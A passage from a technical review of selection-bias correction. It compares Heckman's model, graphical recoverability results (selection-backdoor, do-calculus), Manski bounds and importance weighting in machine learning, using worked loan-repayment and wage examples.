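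This works only if X and Y are associated. If they are independent, every mixture gives the same overall frequency of X. The formal definition still classes P(y | x) as unrecoverable, because it requires a solution for every distribution that fits the graph, including those with no association. An analyst whose data show a strong association can still do the calculation. If the association is weak, small errors in the frequencies of X would produce large errors in the estimated frequency of Y.

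### Turning the formula into a trained model

The sum over c is easy when C has two values. If C is continuous or contains many variables, the analyst would have to estimate its entire distribution for each x. Boeken and colleagues avoid this with a method they call repeated regression, which estimates only averages. It is designed for privileged information, such as the officer's impression:

1. Using the selected cases, fit a model that predicts Y from X and the privileged variable W.
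2. Use this model to predict the outcome for everyone whose X and W are on file, selected or not. These predictions are called pseudo-labels.
3. Fit a second model that predicts the pseudo-labels from X alone.

The method follows from the same independence as Theorem 2, written for averages:

E[Y | X] = E[ E[Y | X, W, S=1] | X ].

In the lower income band, the first model predicts 0.9 for the 500 applicants who impressed the officer and 0.6 for the other 500. The second model uses only income, so it predicts the average, 0.75. The bank can use this second model to score new applicants after the officer has left.

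Repeated regression works with a censored sample that includes W, or with a truncated sample plus external data on X and W. Unlike importance weighting, it doesn't need the probability of selection. But the confidence intervals that software reports for the second model are generally wrong, because the software treats estimated quantities as if they were data, as it does with λ in Heckman's second step.

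One of Boeken and colleagues' examples is a data set from a hospital in Caracas on women who had been tested for cervical cancer. Researchers might want to train a model on it to screen the general population, but some of the women may have come to the hospital because they had symptoms. Testing a random sample of women would solve the problem, but it would mean doing biopsies or similar examinations on women with no medical reason for them. Repeated regression needs only a questionnaire that asks a random sample about symptoms and risk factors. It has to cover enough of them that, among women with the same answers, getting tested is unrelated to having cancer.

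### How well repeated regression works

Boeken and colleagues tested the method on 27,500 simulated data sets. They found all 550 graphs with the right pattern of independences (some with unmeasured common causes) and generated 50 data sets from each, using random nonlinear functions. They also took 506 observations of Boston house prices and hid some of the prices at random, repeating this 500 times. They predicted the price from the number of rooms, with a measure of neighbourhood poverty as the privileged variable.

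The table gives the mean squared error on test cases, whether or not they were selected. The methods used either splines, which fit smooth curves, or regression trees.

| Training method | Simulated data, splines | Simulated data, trees | House prices, splines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.11 | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| Importance weighting, estimated weights | 4.18 | 1.52 | 1.75 |
| Repeated regression | 2.01 | 1.38 | 0.71 |
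| All outcomes available | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

With splines, repeated regression removed about half of the extra error due to selection in the simulations and two thirds of it in the house-price data. With trees, it removed a little over a quarter. A few very poor fits inflated the spline averages for the other methods, but repeated regression also had the lowest median error.

Most of its advantage came from values of X beyond the range of the selected cases. In the simulated graphs where X directly affected selection, its error with splines within that range was 1.46, slightly worse than importance weighting's 1.27. Outside the range, its error was 2.89, against 10.81 for importance weighting. Splines can curve sharply away from the truth where they have no data, and Boeken and colleagues suspect that large weights near the edge make this worse. Trees extrapolate with a flat line, so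 the gap with trees was much smaller, at 1.68 against 1.82.

Repeated regression extrapolates better because the privileged variable is available for everyone and may predict the outcome well. In one of Boeken and colleagues' examples, the average of Y given X is a wavy curve, but Y depends linearly on X and the privileged variable. The first model can learn this linear relationship from the 123 selected cases out of 400 and extend it to the rest. Its error was 8.8, compared with 8.0 for the true curve and 24.1 for uncorrected training. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that this example is extreme and strongly favours their method.

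Theorem 2 doesn't justify this kind of extrapolation, because it requires selected cases at every combination of X and C. At Lending Club, where no funded loan had a credit score below 662, repeated regression would produce a pseudo-label for every declined applicant with a lower score. Those labels would be right only if the relationship learned from scores of 662 and above also held for lower scores, which the lender's data can't confirm.

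Even when every combination occurs, some may be rare. In the lower income band, the 60% repayment rate comes from only 100 loans, so the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the uncorrected one. This increase is small compared with the 9-point bias that the correction removes. If the officer had lent to only 2% of the applicants who failed to impress, the 60% rate would come from 10 loans, and the standard error would rise to nearly 8 points. More data on refused applicants would hardly help, because it would not add the missing repayment records.

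Boeken and colleagues leave open whether correcting for a privileged variable that explains only part of the selection is always better than not correcting.

### Predicting and intervening

Prediction requires P(y | x), the frequency of the outcome among people who have X=x. Answering a causal question requires P(y | do(x)), Pearl's notation for the frequency the outcome would have if somebody set X to x. The two differ when X and Y have a common cause, a problem known as confounding.

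In the credit-score example, 69% of high scorers repay, compared with 40% of low scorers. Thrift explains the whole difference, and the score has no effect on repayment. If a rule change gave everyone a high score, the overall repayment rate would stay at 60%.

The selection-backdoor criterion gives conditions under which adjusting for a set C deals with both confounding and selection. A backdoor path is a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. The conditions are:

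- The members of C that X doesn't affect block every backdoor path from X to Y.
- Those members and X together separate Y from any members of C that X does affect.
- X and C together separate Y from S.
- The selected data include X, Y and C, and the external data include C.

If all four hold, Theorem 5 of the 2014 paper gives the effect:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S=1) P(c).

This formula differs from the prediction formula only in its weights, which are P(c) instead of P(c | x). For high scorers, the repayment rates in the records are 90% for thrifty people and 30% for others. Weighting these rates by the share of high scorers who are thrifty (64%) gives the correct prediction of 69%. Weighting them by the share of all people who are thrifty (50%) gives the correct causal answer of 60%. A lender scoring applicants needs the prediction, while a charity that wants to know whether raising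 people's scores would help them repay needs the causal answer.

Wealth would work as well as thrift for the lender, but it wouldn't help the charity because it doesn't block the backdoor path score ← thrift → repayment.

Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias and Confounding*, extend repeated regression to causal effects and drop the second condition of the selection-backdoor criterion. Their example is the effect of income on loan default when the data include only people who got loans. Financial literacy, which is unmeasured, affects both income and default, but a person's type of job blocks that backdoor path. Income affects spending, which helps to explain who got a loan. Spending also affects default, so the second condition fails.

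Their two-step method first uses the selected cases to fit a model that predicts default from income, job and spending. It then averages the predictions over the spending of people with the same income and job, and averages the result over the jobs in the whole population. This usually requires external data on income as well as on the other variables.

In a linear model that leaves out spending and has one adjustment variable C, repeated regression estimates β₀ + β₁x + β₂E[C | x], while the two-step method estimates β₀ + β₁x + β₂E[C]. For the two-step method, the only external data the analyst needs is the average of C, which might be in a published table.

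When C is unrelated to X, both methods estimate the same quantity. Hafer and Marx prove that their estimates then vary less than those from repeated regression in the linear case when the selected and external samples don't overlap, because repeated regression also has to estimate a relationship between C and X that is zero. The difference disappears as the external sample grows.

In simulations with confounding, the two-step method recovered the causal effect. Repeated regression did not, because it estimates P(y | x), which it generally got right when its own assumptions held. Hafer and Marx also added an unmeasured cause of both selection and the outcome, which violates the independence that both methods need. This biased the two-step estimates, but they were still better than those from uncorrected regression. The result is mildly encouraging for analysts who have only some of the relevant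 variables, although the simulations covered just a few such violations.

### When external data make the answer worse

The selection-backdoor criterion misses some effects that can be recovered from the selected data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues recover one such effect with do-calculus, Pearl's rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x) as ordinary probabilities.

A version of the credit-score example has the same structure. Suppose a lender gives low interest rates mostly to people with high scores, and an analyst wants to know how many people would repay if everyone had a low rate. The records include the score but neither wealth nor thrift. The backdoor path is rate ← score ← thrift → repayment, so the analyst has to hold the score fixed to block it. But doing so opens the path between thrift and wealth, which links repayment to selection, so no available set of variables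 meets the criterion.

The solution is to deal with selection first. If the lender assigned rates without looking at scores, repayment would be independent of selection, because wealth and thrift are unrelated and the records contain the same share of thrifty people as the population. So P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | do(x), S=1). The analyst can then adjust for the score, W, within the records:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w, S=1) P(w | S=1).

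Suppose interest rates have no effect on repayment, so the right answer is 60%. In the records, 82% of people have high scores and repay 63% of the time, while the rest repay 47% of the time, which gives a weighted average of 60%. In the population, only 70% of people have high scores. An analyst who replaced the 82% with this unbiased figure would wrongly get 58%. Selection biases the repayment rate at each score, and these biases cancel only when the rates are weighted by the share of people at each score in the records.

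Bareinboim and Tian (2015), in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias*, developed a systematic way to find such solutions. They also gave a condition for recovering the effect of X on Y from the selected data alone, for graphs without unmeasured common causes. The effect is recoverable if and only if S has no ancestor among Y and the variables that remain ancestors of Y when X is removed from the graph.

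In the loan graph, the list contains repayment and the trait the officer notices. The trait affects approval, so the loan book can't determine the effect of income on repayment, even if it records the trait for every borrower. It determines the repayment rate for each combination of income and trait, but not how common the trait is among all applicants.

For graphs with unmeasured common causes, Bareinboim and Tian gave an algorithm that never returns a wrong formula, but they didn't show that it finds every recoverable effect. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2019) proved that it does in *Identification of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, so if the algorithm fails, no other method can recover the effect from the graph and the selected data.

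### Using external data on only some covariates

The selection-backdoor criterion requires external data on every variable in C, which may be more than the analyst needs. In *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, Correa, Tian and Bareinboim (2018) give the example of a drug study of hospital patients. A genetic condition and severe headaches are relevant covariates, and people with headaches are more likely to go to hospital. Surveys can measure how common headaches are in the population, but genetic tests on a large random sample would be expensive.

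The researchers can do without those tests. Let g stand for the genetic condition and h for headaches. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, g, h, S=1) P(g | h, S=1) P(h),

where the sum runs over all values of g and h. Only P(h) comes from outside the hospital. Headaches are the only direct cause of hospital attendance in the graph, so among people with the same headache status, the genetic condition is as common in the hospital as elsewhere.

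Their general criterion determines when a formula of this kind is correct, for any division of the covariates into those measured externally and those measured only in the selected sample. In one of their graphs, as in the interest-rate example, using external data on an additional covariate makes a valid adjustment invalid.

The criterion is complete for adjustment formulas, but other formulas may work when adjustment doesn't. Correa and colleagues (2019) give an algorithm that combines selected and external data in more general ways, and they prove that it recovers some effects that adjustment cannot. Their completeness proof for Bareinboim and Tian's algorithm covers only selected data, so when the algorithm for combined data fails, the effect may still be recoverable.

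### Experiments with a selected group of patients

Random assignment removes confounding, but it doesn't make the participants representative. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) simulates a trial of a new pneumonia drug that 70% of severely ill patients enter, but only 30% of mildly ill ones. Half of all patients in the population are severely ill. The correction weights the trial's results for severe and mild cases by their proportions in the population.

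| Share of patients who recover | New drug | Standard drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate in the population | 81.3% | 60.0% | 21.3 points |
| Trial, uncorrected | 76.8% | 52.9% | 23.9 points |
| Trial, corrected for severity | 81.6% | 61.3% | 20.3 points |

The trial's uncorrected figures understated recovery on both drugs because the trial contained too many severe cases. They also overstated the new drug's advantage, which is larger for severely ill patients. With about 2,000 patients, the remaining errors in the corrected figures are small enough to be due to chance.

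To decide which variables need external data, He and colleagues use a twin network, a graph with two copies of each variable, one for what happened and one for what would have happened under a given treatment. Both copies share unmeasured causes. If a set of variables separates S from the hypothetical outcome, the analyst can average the trial results over that set's distribution in the population.

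In the pneumonia example, the result is the same as the selection-backdoor formula with severity as C, but He and colleagues start from a biased experiment, whereas the selection-backdoor criterion was designed for observational data. Their abstract describes the criteria as complete, but the two main theorems state only sufficient conditions, so they don't show that the effect is impossible to recover when no separating set exists.

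## Why can Heckman's model identify what the graphical results call unrecoverable?

If a bank doesn't record its loan officer's impressions, Theorem 1 implies that no method can recover the repayment rate for all applicants from the loan book. The same is true of women's wages when unmeasured traits affect both earnings and the decision to work. Yet Heckman's model estimates those wages, and with enough data the estimate is right if the model's assumptions hold.

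The two results don't conflict because Theorem 1 covers every process that fits the graph, while Heckman's result covers only those that also have equations of a particular form and jointly normal errors.

### Heckman's model as a graph

Hünermund and Bareinboim write the wage problem as two equations:

S = 1 if Zδ − η > 0

Y = Xβ + Zγ + ε, known only if S = 1

Here Z stands for a woman's socio-economic characteristics, X for her hours of work, Y for her earnings and η for her reservation level. In the graph, arrows run from Z to S, from Z to Y and from X to Y. The error terms η and ε have no nodes, but they may be correlated, so a dashed arc joins S and Y. No measured variable can block this arc. Hünermund and Bareinboim conclude that nothing can correct the selection bias in this graph without stronger assumptions about functional form.

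Bareinboim and Pearl's version of the problem is harder than Heckman's because the same characteristics enter both equations and there is no instrument. In Heckman's 1976 study, young children, household assets and the husband's wage affected whether a woman worked but not what she could earn. A graph of his version would have an extra node for these variables, with an arrow into S and none into Y. That graph would still fail the test in Theorem 1 because the dashed arc remains.

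The graph shows only which variables appear in Heckman's equations. An arc between S and Y means only that the two may share unmeasured causes. It doesn't require that a single number, ρ, describe the connection, or that the errors be additive.

Heckman's equations fit more than one graph. Suppose there is no shared cause, but the outcome affects selection, so that S = 1 if wγ + αy + u′ > 0. Substituting y = xβ + ε gives a selection index of wγ + αxβ and an error of αε + u′, which is correlated with ε. After rescaling, this is Heckman's model, provided the selection equation includes x. An analyst who uses the model therefore doesn't need to know whether the graph should have a bidirected arc between Y and S or an arrow from Y to S, although P(y | x) is unrecoverable in both graphs.

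### Giving both methods the same data

Theorem 1 assumes a truncated sample, while Heckman's two-step method uses a censored one. The extra information in the censored sample does not explain their different conclusions.

Suppose the bank has the income of every applicant, including those it refused, but no record of the officer's impressions. For each income band, it knows the share of applicants it approved and the repayment rate among them. The repayment rate for everyone is

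P(y | x) = P(y | x, S=1) P(S=1 | x) + P(y | x, S=0) P(S=0 | x).

The bank knows every term except P(y | x, S=0), the rate q at which refused applicants would have repaid. In the lower income band, the officer approved half of the applicants and 84% of those repaid, so the overall repayment rate is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × q.

The graph allows q to take any value. For example, half of the applicants could have a hidden trait, and the officer could approve everyone who has it and refuse everyone else. Applicants with the trait would repay 84% of the time, and those without it would repay at rate q. The trait is an unmeasured common cause of approval and repayment, which the dashed arc permits. The application files and the loan book look the same for every value of q.

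| Repayment rate among refused applicants (q) | Repayment rate among all applicants |
|---|---|
| 0% | 42% |
| 66% (the true rate in the example) | 75% |
| 84% | 84% |
| 100% | 92% |

The same construction works for continuous outcomes. In the earlier numerical example, the true slope was 10 and ρσ was 5. At selection indices of −1, 0 and 1, the average outcomes were −2.4, 4.0 and 11.4 among selected cases, and −10, 0 and 10 among all cases.

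Suppose instead that unselected cases have the same distribution of outcomes as selected cases with the same index. Then there is no selection bias, and the averages for all cases are −2.4, 4.0 and 11.4. The censored sample is unchanged, so an analyst who knows only the graph can't choose between the two accounts.

Heckman's model assumes a linear outcome equation and normal errors, and the second account violates both assumptions. Its averages rise by 6.4 over the first step and 7.4 over the second, so they don't lie on a straight line, and individual outcomes would be slightly skewed around them. An analyst who knows that the equation is exactly linear and the errors are exactly normal can use these small departures to reject the second account and identify the slope of 10.

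The observed outcomes can contradict Heckman's assumptions, for example if they are far more skewed than the model allows. But even a perfect fit to the selected data doesn't confirm what the model implies about the unselected cases.

### When the two methods agree

Now suppose the bank records the officer's impression, W, for every applicant. In the graph, W replaces the dashed arc, so P(y | x, w) equals P(y | x, w, S=1). In Heckman's model, W moves out of the error terms and into the two equations. If the errors have nothing else in common, ρ is zero and the correction term disappears. Both methods therefore lead to the same uncorrected model of repayment given income and W, and to the same 75% when the bank averages the model's predictions over all applicants in the lower band.

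Hünermund and Bareinboim make the corresponding change to the wage problem. They suppose that an analyst can measure the common cause of wages and selection, then combine the selected data with unbiased data on the covariates, for example from a census. Such a variable is hard to find because it would have to capture everything that affects both earning power and the decision to work.

The agreement also depends on normality. If the errors are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence, so ρ = 0 corresponds exactly to a graph with no arc. Under other distributions, errors can be uncorrelated but still dependent. For example, an employer might turn away both the strongest and the weakest applicants. Those hired could then have the same average productivity as all applicants, but a model trained on them would greatly underestimate how often an applicant is exceptionally good or bad.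 A regression that predicts averages would need no correction, but the estimate of P(y | x) would still be biased.

### Bounds without a model of the errors

An analyst who can't measure the common cause and doesn't trust the normal distribution can still calculate a range for the average of y given x. Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, argued that the central difficulty is that the sampling process does not identify this average. He compared restricting the form of the model, as economists had been doing since the 1970s, with an approach he described as new, which uses only the fact that y has a smallest and a largest possible value.

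For loans, those values are 0 and 1. In the lower income band, the repayment rate is lowest if every refused applicant would have defaulted and highest if every one would have repaid:

Lowest: 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0 = 42%

Highest: 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1 = 92%

The range is 50 percentage points wide because the officer refused 50% of applicants. More loans of the same kind would make the estimates of its two ends more precise but would not narrow it.

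These worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful. A bank that needs 80% repayment to break even can't tell from a range of 42% to 92% whether to lend to the whole band. The problem is worse for wages, because they have no upper limit, so there is no upper bound on the average wage women could earn. An analyst could still bound the share of women who could earn more than a given amount, but only 701 of the 2,253 women in Heckman's 1976 sample worked, so that range would be 69 percentage points wide.

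The width at least measures how much of the answer has to come from assumptions. When Heckman's model gives a single figure for a population in which two thirds of outcomes are missing, its equations supply most of the information about those outcomes.

### What an instrument adds

Suppose the bank assigns applications at random to two officers. The strict officer is the one from the original example, who approves 50% of applicants in the lower income band. The lenient officer lends to everyone who impresses and to 80% of the rest, which comes to 90% of applicants, and 76.7% of those loans are repaid. The same calculation for the lenient officer's applicants gives

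Lowest: 0.9 × 0.767 + 0.1 × 0 = 69%

Highest: 0.9 × 0.767 + 0.1 × 1 = 79%

Because the assignment is random, the two groups would have the same repayment rate if everyone got a loan, provided that the exclusion restriction holds. The true rate must then lie in both ranges, so it is between 69% and 79%. Without assuming anything about the errors, the bank now knows that lending to the whole band would lose money.

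In practice, the bank would need many applications to be confident of this. With 1,000 applicants per officer, the standard error of the upper bound is about 1.3 percentage points, so an estimate of 79% would not rule out a rate of 80%.

This argument uses only information in the graph, where the officer has an arrow into S and is connected to repayment only through S, a collider on that path. P(y | x) is still unrecoverable under the formal definition, which requires a single answer, so an unrecoverable quantity can have fairly narrow bounds. If one officer approved everyone, the two bounds would meet. Econometricians call this limiting case identification at infinity.

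The instrument also provides two checks. The difference between the two officers' repayment rates, 84% and 76.7%, shows that approval has a hidden connection with repayment. If the officers' ranges do not overlap, the instrument is invalid, because either the assignment was not random or the officers affect repayment. The ranges would not overlap if, for example, a third officer approved half of the applicants and only 30% of them repaid, which would give that officer a range of 15% to 65%.

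If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer would approve, an assumption economists call monotonicity, the bank can also calculate the repayment rate among applicants on whom the officers disagree. Of every 1,000 applicants, the strict officer would approve 420 who repay, and the lenient officer would approve 690 who repay. The additional 270 must be among the 400 applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve, so 67.5% of those applicants repay.

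A normal model can use the same data to go further. The repayment model for two-valued outcomes has two unknowns in this income band, xβ and ρ. Each officer supplies an equation for the share of applicants who both get a loan and repay it:

Φ₂(xβ, 0, ρ) = 0.42 and Φ₂(xβ, 1.28, ρ) = 0.69.

The solution has a ρ of about 0.39 and an overall repayment rate of about 74%.

| Applicants in the lower band | Share | True repayment rate | Without normality | Normal model |
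|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both officers would approve | 50% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Only the lenient officer would approve | 40% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Both would refuse | 10% | 60% | 0% to 100% | 48% |
| All | 100% | 75% | 69% to 79% | 74% |

The normal model's assumptions are false here, because the trait the officer notices has only two values, but its estimate is still within about a point of the right answer. The estimate is 12 points too low for the applicants both officers would refuse, but they are only a tenth of the total. If the lenient officer had approved 60% of applicants instead of 90%, the model would have had to extrapolate to a much larger group.

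The bank would not see this error, because a model with two unknowns can fit two observed rates perfectly. The bank would need a third officer to test the model.

Monotonicity doesn't narrow the range for all applicants, because it divides the approved applicants into two groups but gives no information about those whom both officers would refuse. Only the normal model turns the 69% to 79% range into a single figure, by extrapolating from the other two groups.

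### What happens when the conditions fail

| | Heckman's model | Recovery from a graph | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Outcomes of selected cases and covariates of all cases | Selected data, plus external data if the features alone don't separate the outcome from selection | Outcomes of selected cases and the share selected at each value of the features |
| Assumptions | Correct equations, jointly normal errors and, in practice, a valid instrument | Correct graph, and selected cases at every combination of values | Known limits on the outcome, and a valid instrument if the analyst uses one |
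| Result | Coefficients and a prediction for any case | A formula for P(y \| x), or no formula | A range for P(y \| x) |
| If the analyst knows that a condition fails | The analyst must change the model | No formula from the selected data alone if the outcome and selection are connected | A wider range, without the instrument |
| If the analyst doesn't know | Usually a wrong estimate with ordinary-looking standard errors, and occasionally an estimate of ρ stuck at 1 or −1 | A wrong answer with no warning | With an invalid instrument, a wrong range or ranges that don't overlap |

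Bareinboim and colleagues argue that their approach is more robust than parametric methods because it assumes nothing about the equations. It is more robust to mistakes about the form of the equations.

But the approach does not protect against mistakes about selection itself. If an analyst leaves out the dashed arc between approval and repayment, the graph passes the test in Theorem 1. The resulting formula gives a repayment rate of 84%, which is 9 percentage points too high. Assuming that ρ is zero in Heckman's model is the same mistake and gives the same answer.

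Using Heckman's model is in one respect more cautious, because it includes hidden selection by default and the analyst estimates its strength from the data. With a graph, the analyst has to decide in advance whether to draw the arc that represents hidden selection. Always drawing it makes P(y | x) impossible to recover from the selected data alone, but leaving it out for convenience may produce a wrong formula.

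### Heckman and Pinto's criticism, and Pearl's reply

Heckman has criticised graph-based methods for leaving out functional form. In *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, Heckman and Pinto (2013) discussed what they saw as the limitations of causal graphs, and particularly of do-calculus, in identifying economic models. Heckman and Pinto (2023) repeated the criticism in *Econometric Causality*, arguing that do-calculus can't use restrictions on the form of the equations or on the covariances of the errors, although economists rely on both.

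Their main example is the generalised Roy model, in which a person chooses between two options, such as going to college or not. An instrument affects the choice but not the outcome, while unmeasured traits affect both. Nobody observes what would have happened to that person under the other option. The model therefore contains two selection problems like the one in the loan example, one for each option.

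Heckman and Pinto apply the rules of do-calculus to this model and find that the rules yield only the basic properties of an instrument. The instrument is as good as randomly assigned, and it affects the outcome only through the choice. The rules do not give the effect of the choice on the outcome.

To get further, Heckman and Pinto assume that the choice equation is separable, meaning that a person chooses the first option if some function of the instrument is at least as large as some function of the unmeasured traits. They can then rewrite the rule as

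T = 1 if P(Z) ≥ U.

T is the choice and P(Z) is the probability of choosing the first option given the instrument Z. U measures a person's unobserved resistance to that option on a scale from 0 to 1. If P(Z) takes many values in the data, the analyst can estimate the average outcome at each level of resistance from how outcomes change as P(Z) rises.

If approval follows this rule, the strict officer approves applicants with U up to 0.5, and the lenient officer approves those with U up to 0.9. The 67.5% repayment rate is then the average for applicants with U between 0.5 and 0.9. A graph can't express the separability assumption behind this figure, because the arrows from the officer and the hidden trait into approval are the same whether or not the equation is separable.

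In *Reflections on Heckman and Pinto's "Causal Analysis After Haavelmo"*, Pearl (2013) replied that this is not a limitation. He and others had designed graphs to represent unrestricted functions, and he compared the complaint to calling multiplication limited because it can't perform addition. Do-calculus correctly classifies the Roy model as unidentifiable without functional restrictions, and Heckman and Pinto identify it only after adding one.

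Pearl also argued that because do-calculus is complete, it is useful even to economists who intend to use parametric models. When do-calculus can't identify an effect, the analyst has, in Pearl's words, a "license to give up and start searching for plausible parametric assumptions". Without first doing the nonparametric analysis, the analyst can't know whether those assumptions are necessary.

His example is the front-door model, in which a treatment affects an outcome only through an intermediate variable, and a hidden cause affects the treatment and the outcome but not the intermediate variable. Data on the three measured variables determine the effect whatever the form of the equations, although an economist might expect the hidden cause to make functional restrictions necessary, as it does in the Roy model. Heckman and Pinto accept this result and use the same model to show what do-calculus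 can do.

The interest-rate example shows that the point applies to selection too. The selected data alone determined the effect of interest rates on repayment, even though no available set of variables met the selection-backdoor criterion. An analyst who went straight to Heckman's correction would have assumed normal errors unnecessarily. Hünermund and Bareinboim likewise recommend starting with the most flexible model and adding functional restrictions only when no more can be learned from it, an approach they credit to Manski. They accept that economic theory can sometimes justify such restrictions.

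Pearl's argument is convincing for Theorem 1, but in 2013 he overstated how much was settled. He described identification in nonparametric models without feedback loops as a solved problem, including under selection bias. Theorem 1 appeared in 2014, and the completeness proof for causal effects from selected data came only in 2019. That proof doesn't cover combinations of selected and external data, so an analyst who needs both can't yet use Pearl's argument to justify giving up.

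Pearl also described the graphical treatment of selection as a "nonparametric" extension of Heckman's approach. His exercises are about which variables an analyst would have to measure, with the help of sources such as a census, to correct for selection. This replaces Heckman's remedy, modelling the effect of the common cause, with measuring the cause itself. When nobody can measure that cause, the semiparametric estimators are closer to an extension of Heckman's method, since they still allow for the hidden connection but don't assume a normal distribution.

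Heckman and Pinto are right that an analyst who used only do-calculus would miss useful results. Pearl responds that his wider framework can incorporate assumptions such as linearity and monotonicity, and that the graph helps show when they would be useful. The two sides differ less here than their language suggests, since both accept that the Roy model needs a restriction that its graph doesn't contain.

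How much monotonicity helps depends on the question. If the bank wants to know whether the strict officer should become as lenient as the other officer, it needs the repayment rate of the extra borrowers. With monotonicity, the bank can calculate that rate as 67.5%, which is below the 80% it needs to break even. If the bank wants a single repayment rate for everyone in the band, monotonicity is not enough, because 10% of applicants would have no repayment records under either officer.

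## How do the corrections perform when used to train predictors?

The usual correction in machine learning is importance weighting, which weights each selected case to represent similar missing cases. Its standard form assumes selection on observables. For selection on unobservables, several researchers have built Heckman's correction into predictors, and the results depend heavily on whether the data contain an instrument.

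### Deriving the weights

A learning algorithm normally looks for the model h with the lowest average loss ℓ(h(x), y), for example the lowest squared error. The user cares about the average over the target population, but training covers only the selected cases, which have the distribution

P(x, y | S=1) = P(x, y) × P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1).

Weighting each selected case by P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x, y) cancels the extra factors, so the weighted average loss among selected cases equals the average loss in the population:

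E[ℓ × P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x, y) | S=1] = E[ℓ].

This works for any kind of selection, as long as every case has some chance of entering the sample. In the loan example's lower income band, the officer lends to 56% of those who would repay and 32% of those who would default. Dividing the 420 repaid loans by 0.56 and the 80 defaults by 0.32 gives 750 applicants who would repay and 250 who would default, which yields the correct repayment rate of 75%.

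The bank can't calculate these weights, because it doesn't know how the refused applicants would have behaved. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) avoided the problem by assuming selection on observables, so that P(S=1 | x, y) equals P(S=1 | x), which an analyst can estimate from a censored sample.

Zadrozny assumed that selection does not depend on the outcome once the model's inputs are known. Zadrozny accepted that this assumption might be false but thought it more realistic than assuming no bias at all. To make it true, Zadrozny advised giving the model every variable that affects selection, such as the ones doctors use to decide who gets a treatment. When selection still depends on the outcome, Zadrozny saw no hope of learning the right relationship unless the data include variables that fully account for selection, for both selected and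 unselected cases.

Zadrozny also recommended applying the weights by resampling. The analyst keeps each selected case with probability proportional to its weight, then trains any ordinary classifier on the cases that remain.

### Which learners need weights?

Under Zadrozny's assumption, P(y | x) is the same among selected cases as in the population, so weights matter only for learners that also depend on how common each value of x is. Zadrozny calls these learners global and the others local.

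To test the distinction between local and global learners, Zadrozny took a standard set of census records and made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training data. For logistic regression, a local learner, the gap between the error rates with biased and unbiased data shrank as the training set grew. Naive Bayes is a global learner that treats features as independent within each class, and its error rate rose as the biased training set grew. A soft-margin support vector machine, which tolerates some training errors, improved with more data, but the gap between biased and unbiased training stayed the same.

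Decision trees unexpectedly performed very well. Zadrozny had classed them as global because selection changes which splits look best. The class frequencies at the ends of the branches may still be correct even if the splits are poor, which could explain the result.

The result for logistic regression holds only if the log-odds are linear in the features. If they are not, weights would change the fitted curve.

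### Weights without selection probabilities

Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006), correct for selection bias without estimating selection probabilities. Their method, kernel mean matching, requires the features of a sample from the target population but not its outcomes. It weights the selected cases so that the averages of a very large set of nonlinear functions of the features are as close as possible to those in the target sample. Because the set is so large, matching these averages amounts to matching the whole distribution of the features.

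Like Zadrozny's, the method requires P(y | x) to be the same in both groups. It beat unweighted training in all 23 experiments with artificial selection and was the most accurate method tested in 13 of them. It sometimes did better than weights based on the true selection probabilities.

In one test, Huang and colleagues deliberately broke the assumption that selection depends only on the recorded features. They kept 90% of malignant tumours and 10% of benign ones in a set of breast cancer records. Their weights still reduced the error, probably because the two kinds of tumour look so different that matching the features nearly restores the right mix of outcomes. The weights would not work for borrowers who have the same recorded features and differ only in an unrecorded trait.

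Large weights are a problem even when they are correct. In Huang and colleagues' bound on how closely the averages will match, the contribution of the selected cases depends on B²/m, where B is the largest possible weight and m is the number of selected cases. By that measure, 10,000 cases with weights of up to 10 are worth no more than 100 cases with equal weights. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, described the same problem with reweighting when selection is strong and data are limited, and proposed a classifier designed for the worst case instead.

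### Why exact weights can still fail

Suppose the bank knows each applicant's exact chance of approval given income. In the lower band that chance is 50% for everyone, so every loan gets a weight of 2 and the estimated repayment rate is still 84%. The weights correct the mix of incomes in the loan book, but the error is in the repayment rate at each income.

Weights that use more information about selection can increase the error. Suppose the bank randomly assigns 1,000 applicants each to the strict officer, who approves 50% of applicants in this band, and the lenient one, who approves 90%.

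| | Strict officer | Lenient officer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans granted | 500 | 900 | 1,400 |
| Loans repaid | 420 | 690 | 1,110 |
| Repayment rate | 84% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Weight per loan | 2 | 1.11 | |
| Weighted repayment rate | 84% | 76.7% | 80.3% |

Exact weights move the estimate from 79.3% to 80.3%, further from the true rate of 75%, because they give half of the total weight to the strict officer's borrowers, who are the most favourably selected. The same thing happens in Heckman's model at any value of x where an instrument varies, because the cases with the lowest chance of selection have the largest average errors and the largest weights.

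Adding the officer's identity to the model's inputs doesn't help either. The model would learn to predict 84% for the strict officer's applicants and 76.7% for the lenient officer's, both too high. Zadrozny's advice to include every variable that affects selection is therefore safe only if the recorded variables account for all the dependence between selection and the outcome.

### Adding Heckman's correction to a predictor

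When Zadrozny wrote, Heckman's procedure seemed limited to linear regression. Early attempts to use it in machine learning stayed close to that form.

In *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias*, Du, Wu and Tong (2021) added both λ and a fairness constraint to a linear regression. One version of the constraint requires two groups, such as black and non-black law students, to have the same average prediction. They were concerned that a model could meet this requirement among the selected cases but violate it in the population.

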